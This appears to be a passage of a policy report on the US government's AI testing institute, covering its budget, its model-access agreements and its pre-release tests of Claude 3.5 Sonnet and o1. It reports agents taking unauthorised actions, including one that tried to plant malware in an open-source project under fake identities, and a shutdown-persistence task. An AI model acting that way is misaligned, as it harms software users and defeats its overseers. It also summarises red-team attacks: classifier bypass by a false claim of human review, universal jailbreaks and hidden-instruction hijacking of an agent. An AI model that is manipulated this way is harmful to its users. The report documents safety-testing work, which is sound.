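The institute also had little influence. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name the institute among the agencies involved, according to a CNBC report cited by PYMNTS. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had left in March and had not been replaced. The institute spent the summer with a part-time head and no obvious advocate in the White House. Trump gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, only in October.

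The institute's second change of name seems to have followed from Trump's choice of words, whereas Lutnick's renaming in 2025 came with a revised list of duties. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and in September 2026 he ordered officials to use it in government documents, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He signed an executive order replacing the older term on 29 September, according to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's web page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*, and staff last edited it the day after the order. By 12 October the institute was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

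### What $10 million a year can pay for

The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. The US institute's budget is no larger than when it started. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in March 2024, seven months before Biden signed NSM-25. Biden then gave it new duties without new money, and Trump's officials added the work on Chinese models.

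The comparison with Britain somewhat exaggerates the difference in testing capacity. The British institute also funds outside research, while in the United States other agencies' budgets cover the classified cyber and nuclear tests. Even so, $10 million is very little for the work described in section 3.3.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each specialist costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, and that a quarter of the budget is spent on computing and contractors. The institute could then employ 30 people. Suppose half of them test new American models, while the others write guidance, develop standards and study Chinese systems. The institute works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others. If those three each release four significant models a year, the testers would have to finish one model a month. With five people each for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry,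 they would have about four weeks per model, and any delay would run into the next test.

An office of that size could manage the two tests that Biden asked for within 180 days, but it could not examine every major release thoroughly. It would have to choose among models, test each for fewer dangers or rely more on developers' reports of their own tests. On the same assumptions, the 15 technical experts allowed under Obernolte's bill could double the number of testers.

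OpenAI had also called for more money and support for the institute by August, according to ABC News. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check on them. The institute would be a natural choice for that job, so its workload may well grow. But each test of a company's promises would take staff away from testing new models.

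### Moving closer to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters relayed the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Four weeks later the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which institute officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

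The Associated Press relied on two former officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The Information relied on a White House official and a senior Commerce official. The general direction is fairly well supported because both current and former officials described it, but it is unclear how formal the arrangement is and how many people it covers.

The change also started earlier than news coverage suggests. According to the Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute jointly about six months before, which would have been around April, the month the White House removed Burns.

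Critics fear that the White House could politicise the institute's judgements on matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften its findings to please the technology industry. In the Associated Press article, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would do such work. Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

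The institute never had legal independence, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president can fire, and no statute protects its director. The White House was already meant to see test results under Biden, who wanted the institute to report to the president through the national security adviser. But the testers then answered to managers at a measurement agency with no stake in the outcome, and the new arrangement would have at least some of them answer to the people who make AI policy.

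That matters most when the White House is in a dispute with a company. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. If testers had to judge whether such a model was dangerous, their superiors would already have taken a position. Testers could also face the opposite pressure if the White House wanted a favoured company's model released quickly.

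The argument for the move is that the institute had not done well at a distance from the White House. It had no permanent director and no named role in Gold Eagle, and a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing its leadership closer. An office that can only advise needs someone powerful to listen. In the water-utility example, a warning from a nearby office might reach the president's advisers in an hour, while one from NIST might take a week.

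So far, there is more evidence for the worry about independence. The White House has already removed one director, reportedly because of links to a particular company, while the extra money is still only a hope and would need Congress's approval. By August the institute had also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if anyone softens a finding. But on 24 November it did ask for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure the extra help a person gets from a model.

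## The agreements that gave the government access to models

The institute could not require companies to share their models, so it could serve as industry's contact for testing only if they agreed to take part. NIST announced the first two agreements, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI, on 29 August 2024, eight weeks before Biden signed NSM-25.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2024

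According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the two memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute could not have taken a company to court if it withdrew. The agreements still went further than the safety commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration because, as FedScoop noted, they let the government review the models themselves.

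Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the text of the agreements, so outsiders can't tell what counts as a "major" new model. For example, it is unclear whether a company had to give the institute access to a cheaper version of an existing model or a large update to one. NIST's announcement mentions no deadline for handing over a model and no requirement to fix what testers found.

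These agreements may explain the modest target in section 3.3. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* noted at the time that Biden's instruction to pursue tests of "at least two" frontier models followed agreements the institute already had. Two companies had signed, so Biden may have asked for little more than the institute had already arranged.

### From first notice to release

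A full agreement would have to settle at least eight points. No public document gives any terms for five of them, and the only public source on the other three is an official summary.

| Step | What the parties need to settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How early the company tells the institute that a model is coming | No public document |
| Access | Which models the institute receives, and when | Summary: major new models, before and after release |
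| Form of access | Whether testers use the company's interface or receive the model's weights | No public document |
| Safeguards | Whether testers get a version that answers dangerous requests | Summary: developers "frequently" provide one |
| Confidentiality | Who may see the findings, and who may publish them | No public document |
| Time | How many days testers have before release | No public document |
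| Feedback | What the institute tells the company, and whether the company must respond | Summary: the institute suggests improvements; nothing on responses |
| Release | Who decides whether the model goes out | No public document; the company decides unless some other law applies |

Most of what outsiders know about the practice comes from accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published on the same day in September 2025. Two weeks later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed the work in three paragraphs and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The companies therefore chose what the public learned, and they had an incentive to pick cases that ended well.

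Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave American and British government testers access that an ordinary attacker would not have. They received several versions of its models, from completely unprotected ones to ones with every safeguard switched on, so they could find an attack that worked on a weakly protected version and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them internal documents on its safeguards and live scores from the classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

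OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access of similar depth for the British institute. British testers received versions with some guardrails removed and could read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. For the American institute, OpenAI mentions only early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The American testers may have had further access that OpenAI does not mention.

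Neither company says whether the American institute received model weights. When testers use an interface, the model normally stays on the developer's computers, which process every question, and that is awkward if the questions are secret. With the weights, testers can run the model on government machines, but the developer has to trust them with its most valuable asset. NIST has since said that its agreements support testing "in classified environments", which would be hard to do over an ordinary commercial connection. However, a company could install the model in a secure facility itself and keep control of the weights, so NIST's statement does not show whether the institute received them.

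According to OpenAI, British testers began probing its biological safeguards in May 2025, about two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent and three before GPT-5, and met its staff roughly once a week. Anthropic mentions daily contact with its government partners "during critical phases". No comparable dates are public for the American institute, so outsiders can't tell how long it usually had for testing.

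Both companies say they fixed flaws that government testers had found. Testers got past Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that one method.

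The American institute's work on ChatGPT Agent shows why access after release matters too. Its testers found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with hidden instructions to hijack the agent, and succeeded in about half of their attempts. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers had seen the product before its release, but OpenAI's account suggests they found these flaws only afterward.

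Nothing in the published summaries of the agreements gives the institute a say over a model's release. The White House has intervened outside the agreements, though. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in widely used software, with 50 organisations and planned to add 70 more. The White House opposed the expansion, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. It is not public whether the institute's tests contributed to this opposition. If they did, developers would have a reason to be less candid with the institute.

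### Three more companies and a count of 40

On 5 May 2026 the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had also renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directions and America's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

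The changes to those two agreements are not public. NIST's 2024 announcement was about safety research, while the 2026 one is about national security and "the state of international AI competition". The 2026 announcement also mentions versions with reduced safeguards, testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies, none of which are in the 2024 one. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar terms on safeguards in 2024. That may be true, since Anthropic was supplying unprotected models by 2025, but NIST's 2024 announcement does not confirm it.

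The participation of other agencies fits the contact role in section 3.3 well, because a company could sign with one office and specialists from elsewhere in government could join the tests under the same agreement. NIST credited the role to Lutnick and did not mention NSM-25, which was then still in force. But the memorandum called for a working contact, whatever the motive for providing one, and the institute had agreements with five leading developers. The contact tasking therefore counts as carried out. The evidence is fairly firm, because several of the companies have confirmed the arrangement.

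Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes part of one agreement, under which Microsoft and NIST are to jointly develop methods, datasets and workflows for testing how AI systems fail or how people could misuse them. Microsoft knows its own systems best, so its help should improve the tests, but it will also be helping to design the kind of test that its own models have to face. The post gives no terms on timing, confidentiality or release.

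In the same announcement, NIST said that the institute had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is the best public figure for the institute's output, but it is not necessarily a count of models tested before release. It may also include assessments after release and "other research", since the preceding sentence in the announcement mentions all three. NIST did not say how many evaluations took place before release. Counting only those on models still unreleased in May 2026 would understate that number, because the institute had also tested models before release that were public by then. For example, Anthropic reports that the institute tested safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the company deployed them.

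NIST also did not explain what counts as one evaluation. If testers count cyber, biological and chemical tests of the same model separately, 40 evaluations could cover as few as 14 models. The institute's first agreements were about 20 months old by then, so it had averaged two evaluations a month. That is fast for an office with $10 million a year, which suggests that many of the evaluations were narrower than a full examination of a new model.

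The count is good evidence that the institute kept testing under both presidents. But NIST published it without listing the models, dates or developers, so it is little help in judging how thoroughly the institute tested or how many dangers it caught in time.

### Developers without an agreement

By late June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to give the government access to its models. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the administration had been pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models. A Meta spokesman told reporters that "we hope to sign the agreement soon" (Quartz, 2026). Meta had released its latest model, Muse Spark, in April without an agreement giving the institute the right to see it first.

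Meta has since moved closer to the government. It attended a White House briefing on the new testing framework on 4 August, according to Fortune (2026). On 29 September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is separate from the testing agreements and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Meta has signed an agreement with the institute. Nvidia was also not among the five companies known to have agreements in May.

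All five developers belong to American groups, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. NIST has announced no agreement with a Chinese developer, and one is hard to imagine. The institute still tests Chinese models after their release. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models using nine public benchmarks and its own test of how well the models could port software tools from one programming language to another. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so testers need no permission. But once a model has been downloaded around the world, a warning can only help people prepare for its misuse.

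The testing framework that the White House finished in August 2026 would not close this gap, because it reportedly covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private (Fortune, 2026).

### When access depends on consent

Under a voluntary agreement, a company can stop cooperating, or cooperate too late for the tests to be of much use. The Congressional Research Service listed both risks in its July 2026 analysis of Trump's new scheme, which gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model. These risks apply at least as much to the institute's agreements, for which no minimum access period has been made public.

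There is no public report of a developer withholding a model from the US institute after signing an agreement. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders might never hear of a refusal. The institute does not publish a list of the models it expected to receive.

Britain's experience shows how quickly access can end. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had allowed tests of the previous version. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the institute therefore could not test the model while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI either.

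The Trump administration was also partly responsible. It had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, and it dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). It is unclear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, but an institute that relies on developers' goodwill can lose access because of a third party's politics.

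A developer may also have a good reason to limit access, because the versions most useful to testers are also the most dangerous to share. When the British institute tested AI agents with internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to slip malware into a real open-source project, using fake identities to win over a maintainer. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls.

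One defence of the voluntary agreements is that they gave the government access to models sooner than legislation would have. That defence has held up well, since more than two years after the first agreements, Congress still has not required companies to submit models for testing.

There is also some evidence that willing companies give more than a law could easily require. Anthropic was in daily contact with testers, and OpenAI built custom versions to suit the British institute's latest findings. OpenAI argues that ongoing collaboration can go deeper than one-off tests before release. This evidence comes from companies with an interest in staying unregulated, and the United States has no compulsory testing to compare it with. Still, their accounts are specific, and the fixes would have been hard to achieve with a single inspection.

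But deep access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models doesn't help the government test the models of a company that declines to sign an agreement. A law could set a minimum for all companies, such as a fixed number of days to test every frontier model, and companies could still volunteer more. At least one signatory does not think that voluntary agreements are enough. Anthropic (2026) has proposed legally requiring the largest developers to test their models for catastrophic risks and answer to an agency "with the authority to act on the results".

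By mid-2026 the agreements were also less voluntary than they looked. Officials were pressing Meta to sign shortly after the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds, according to Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper. The report supports Mills's account of the export-licence letter. A Commerce spokesman called the approach to Meta "standard practice", but a company that had seen the government restrict a rival's models might reasonably decide that signing was safer than refusing.

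## Testing two frontier models within 180 days

The institute had until 22 April 2025 to "pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier AI models" before their developers released them. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed it to meet that minimum on time. It is less clear whether the tests covered every danger on Biden's list and how much a short test can reveal about a model.

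In subsection 3.3(e)(i) of the memorandum, the White House told the institute to assess whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of "biological and/or chemical weapons"
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models that can do these things
- create other risks that the institute identified

A model that was not dangerous itself could still cause concern if it was good at building dangerous ones. The institute also had to tell the developer and the national security adviser about any risks it found.

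### How the testers worked

In late 2024 the institute published detailed results for two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it had tested alongside the British AI Safety Institute. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024), the two offices had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. Each office chose and ran its own tests, and they helped each other interpret the findings. They published separate technical reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

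For most tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent by connecting it to software tools so that it could act as well as answer. Their program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, which the program ran in a sealed-off virtual computer. The program then added the result to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model solved the task or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests.

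Before the full run, staff practised on a separate set of tasks and read the logs to find their own mistakes, such as a confusing prompt. They wanted to avoid blaming the model for a fault in the test.

The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges. A tester hides a string of text, called the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and find it. The testers usually gave a model ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Several attempts are more realistic than one because an attacker can see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

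They also ran older models through the same tests to see whether the new model added to the capabilities already available to the public. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its June 2024 version, OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, o1-preview, an early version of o1. For o1, they added the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the comparison models.

### The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

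The table gives each new model's score next to the best comparison model's score. The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much a score might change with a different sample of tasks.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American hacking challenges, ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0 ± 8.0% | 35.0 ± 7.6% |
| American hacking challenges, one attempt | 26.5 ± 6.6% | 25.8 ± 6.5% | 34.5 ± 7.1% | 29.8 ± 6.9% |
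| British hacking challenges, non-expert level, ten attempts | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| British hacking challenges, apprentice level, ten attempts | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| American AI development tasks | 57.3 ± 7.3% | 46.2 ± 5.3% | 47.7 ± 4.0% | 48.7 ± 6.9% |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British machine learning tasks | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

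Two of these figures conflict with other passages in the reports. The Sonnet report's summary gives 48% instead of 46.2% for the best comparison model in AI development. The o1 report's summary gives 46% for o1 on the apprentice challenges, but its detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%.

The US institute took its hacking challenges from Cybench, a public set of 40 from professional-level competitions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 of them, no better than the models already on sale. o1 solved 18, including every challenge the other models had solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them had. Those three were the clearest sign of a new capability in either report, though they are a small sample. No model in either round solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

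The British institute used 47 challenges and kept 32 of them private so that developers could not train a model on the answers. Its experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in the field. Both models did well at the non-expert level but failed most apprentice challenges.

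British experts also tried helping Claude 3.5 Sonnet with challenges it had failed. In one, it could not write a working attack even after they gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code. In a harder one, it found two of the three weaknesses, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic flaw central to the task.

For biology, the American testers used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of practical laboratory research. The questions cover tasks such as working with DNA sequences, correcting a faulty protocol and reading a table in a paper. The testers compared the models with PhD-level biologists who had answered the same questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the biologists on tables and, with biology software, slightly beat them on DNA and protein sequences. It did worse on cloning, protocols and figures. o1 matched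 the biologists only on tables. The British institute also tested biology but chose not to publish its results.

The institute suspected that models were getting some answers by ruling out the wrong choices, so it rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer choices. o1 and most of the other models generally did worse. The drop somewhat overstates the models' weakness on these questions, because many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

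In the American AI development tasks, the model had to improve another AI system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead was not statistically significant, and o1 was level with o1-preview.

The most worrying results concerned safeguards, which the testers examined only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the version of o1 they received did not yet have all of its safeguards. When the American testers made harmful requests directly, 98% of the replies received the lowest score for helpfulness. They then tried four jailbreaks, most of them public. With each one, at least half of the replies scored four or five out of five.

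British testers reused, unchanged, an attack they had developed against the June version. It made the new model comply with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 97.8% within five attempts. The attack barely reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, so an attacker would have lost little capability by using it. Under another attack, the model agreed to carry out 84.4% of malicious multi-step tasks, up from 12.9%.

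An AI model graded the American replies. It gave the same score as the institute's staff on only 32 of 50 sample replies, though it was within one point on 47. Errors of that size could not account for a change from 2% to more than half. The grader was an unreleased version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests, so Anthropic was already giving the institute access to such a model in 2024.

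Progress after these tests looked slow at first. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the new model solved 15 of 34 Cybench challenges in the company's own tests, compared with 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But by the spring of 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which could attack software in everyday use. Anthropic (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as the faster and cheaper companion to a larger model. The 2024 scores are a useful record of what the institute could measure at the time, but they are almost no help in judging the risks from current models.

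### What a short test can establish

A score in a test like these is best read as a lower bound. It proves that the model can do at least that much, but somebody with better prompts, better tools or more patience may get more out of it. Several results in the two reports show how large the difference can be:

- Biology software significantly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about DNA and protein sequences.
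- o1 averaged 47.7% on the AI development tasks, but its best result from ten attempts at each task averaged 81.0%.
- When the testers asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, it matched the human experts.

Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet are a more dramatic example. The model solved none of four challenges that required attacking several connected machines. Researchers then gave it a program that handled the low-level details of an attack, and it stole all the target data in two of three simulated networks. The tasks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, and Anthropic notes that the program did not yet work outside those simulations. Still, an evaluator who had run only the four challenges would have badly underestimated what the model could do with help.

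The testers' own choices also affected the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of the British apprentice challenges in its own test and 46% a few weeks later, when it was retested as a comparison for o1. On the American AI development tasks, its score fell from 57.3% to 48.6%. The cause is hard to isolate because the sets of tasks differed slightly between the rounds and the later round used the public version of the model. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that their error ranges do not account for changes in how they built the agents, so the ± figures understate the true uncertainty.

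o1 was especially likely to have been underrated. The early version that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output, and the testers could only partly correct for this. The British institute said that, in the time it had, it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Both offices also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks.

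More time would not always have helped. Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 messages raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the American hacking challenges by less than one percentage point, although o1 kept solving more as the limit rose. New techniques probably matter more than extra steps, and the public has years to discover them. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, written after the British institute tested the June version of Sonnet before its release, said it would be unsurprising if evaluators with limited access missed dangerous capabilities that users later brought out.

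Scores can also overstate a model's ability, because its developer may have trained it on public challenges and their solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on the British institute's private challenges than on its public ones, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. Even an accurate score only measures success at puzzles, while an attack on a real company involves defenders, unfamiliar systems and a great deal of preparation. The lower bound therefore applies to the tasks in the test, and connecting them to real harm requires further evidence.

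All this makes the tests much better at detecting a danger than at ruling one out. A single working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, so the findings on safeguards are the most solid in either report. A low score in biology could mean that the model was incapable or that the testers did not know how to use it. A high score would have been inconclusive too. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that once a model matches human experts on biology questions, evaluators need other methods, such as testing whether people with AI help do better in a real laboratory.

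In both reports, the two offices called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned readers not to treat them as a sign of whether a model was safe or suitable for release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* adds that more time and resources could have broadened the findings and changed the conclusions.

### Did the tests meet Biden's terms?

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. (One passage in the technical report gives 10 October, probably by mistake.) The testers had sent Anthropic their findings by then, and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the test took place before release, so the memorandum cannot have prompted it. The test still counts, but a stricter reader might want two tests conducted after 24 October.

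o1 is one of them. OpenAI released it on 5 December, 42 days after the memorandum, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirms that both institutes had tested a version of it first. The start date is not public. But the testers compared o1 with the public version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so at least some of the work took place after 22 October.

Anthropic reports in its system card that both institutes tested a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before release, and that the company drew on their analysis when deciding which safeguards the model needed. Wu (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, dates the release to 24 February 2025, day 123 of the 180. Trump had been in office for five weeks by then, though the institute may have done some of the testing under Biden. Neither the institute nor Anthropic appears to have published the scores.

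The American institute may have run a further test before the deadline. OpenAI (2025) dated its system card for o3 and o4-mini 16 April, six days before the 180 days ran out. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a company that is evidently OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British institutes and several private testers, and that it reported their findings in documents such as the o3 card. The company did not specifically say in its response that the American institute had tested o3.

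In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but this exercise does not count toward the two models. Llama was already public, the tests used general benchmarks, including one on languages, and NIST described the aim as learning how to run tests jointly.

The institute therefore tested enough models. Its coverage of the listed capabilities was less even:

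| Capability in the memorandum | Published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Published tests of o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | 87 hacking challenges | 87 hacking challenges |
| Biological weapons | Laboratory research questions, and jailbreaks | Laboratory research questions |
| Chemical weapons | Jailbreaks only | None |
| Autonomous malicious behaviour | A phishing task, and jailbreaks of agents | Phishing and shutdown tasks |
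| Developing other dangerous models | General AI development tasks | General AI development tasks |

The tests covered hacking most thoroughly. In biology, the institute tested skills that both weapons makers and ordinary biologists need. US AISI and UK AISI stated publicly that they had not tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with other clearly dangerous work. They may have run more sensitive tests without publishing them.

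The tests of autonomous malicious behaviour came mostly from the British side. In one task, the agent had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that stole users' access keys. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 20% of its attempts in the first round and 60% in the second, so the results show that the model could do this but barely measure how well. In another task, which the British institute added for o1, the agent had to ensure that a program kept working after the agent was shut down, despite an adversary's attempts to stop it. o1 succeeded in 11% of its attempts. Both tasks measure whether a model can do such things when told to, which is what the memorandum called for, but not whether it would do them unprompted.

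The testers' reason for covering the development of other models was almost the same as Biden's. They wrote that a model of little use for hacking might still help someone build one that was good at it. They had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Biden signed the memorandum, so its drafters had probably consulted the institute or borrowed from its plans. Neither report includes a test of whether a model could *deploy* other models, which was also on the list.

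Chemical weapons are the most obvious gap in the testing. The testers' harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet included some about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and the jailbreaks worked on that category too. But the grader scored how helpful a reply looked without correct answers to check it against, so a confident, detailed reply that was chemically wrong could have scored well. The test therefore shows that the safeguards were weak, but not whether the model knew enough to help anyone make a weapon. The o1 report doesn't cover chemistry.

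Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have filled the gap. Anthropic wrote that the institutes tested the model across the domains in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. One domain covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Taken literally, Anthropic's statement means that the institutes tested for chemical weapons, but also for nuclear ones, a task Biden had assigned to the Energy Department. The statement is therefore more likely a loose description, and a biology test alone could have justified it.

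The institute can largely be excused for omitting chemical weapons, because Biden asked about "biological and/or chemical weapons" and it could comply by testing biology alone. It had less excuse under subsection 3.3(c), which lists chemical weapons separately among the risks that its lasting testing programme was supposed to cover.

This report rates the tasking as "carried out". The institute had only to pursue two tests, and it completed at least two on models released between the memorandum and the deadline, in addition to its test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, as the memorandum required. Whether the White House also received them is a separate question. The evidence for the o1 test is very firm because the government published the results and OpenAI confirmed the test. The evidence for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet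 test is one paragraph from Anthropic, which had little reason to invent a test that two governments could have denied. Published results exist for only one model released after 24 October, but Biden had not told the institute to publish anything.

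## Guidance for developers and benchmarks for general capabilities

The institute's tests helped only the companies that gave it their models. Biden also gave it two tasks that could help every developer, both due on 22 April 2025. It had to issue guidance on testing models and managing their risks, and develop or recommend ways to measure general abilities such as mathematics and coding.

### Five topics and two drafts

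In subsection 3.3(e)(ii) of the memorandum, the White House told the institute to advise developers of dual-use foundation models on at least five topics, lettered A to E:

- A: how to measure abilities that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or automate cyberattacks
- B: how to address societal risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate others
- C: how to develop measures that prevent malicious or improper use
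- D: how to test whether safety and security measures work
- E: how to manage risk throughout a model's life, from before development to release

The institute had already published a draft called NIST AI 800-1 in July 2024, three months before the memorandum, according to the AI Alliance, one of the groups that commented on it. It released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) cites the memorandum's subsection 3.3(e)(ii) in a footnote, which shows that the institute had the tasking in mind.

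The Federal Register notice describes two new appendices in the second draft of AISI's guidance, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. They contain most of the draft's detail on how to measure capabilities relevant to chemical and biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed fuller advice for other companies in the supply chain and more detail on timing, which both bear on how to manage risk throughout development and deployment.

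Critics of the first draft doubted that developers could follow it. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance. The institute concedes in a footnote to the second draft that the science may not yet allow a developer to fully achieve some of the objectives. In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for a way to report incidents after release. The second draft advises developers to share verified reports of misuse with incident databases and other companies, but does not create a reporting system.

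| Topic | What the second draft offers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A. Measuring weapon and cyber abilities | Two appendices on designing tests, from question sets to laboratory studies | Detailed |
| B. Societal risks | Some advice on sexual images of children and intimate images of real people, but no appendix | Thin |
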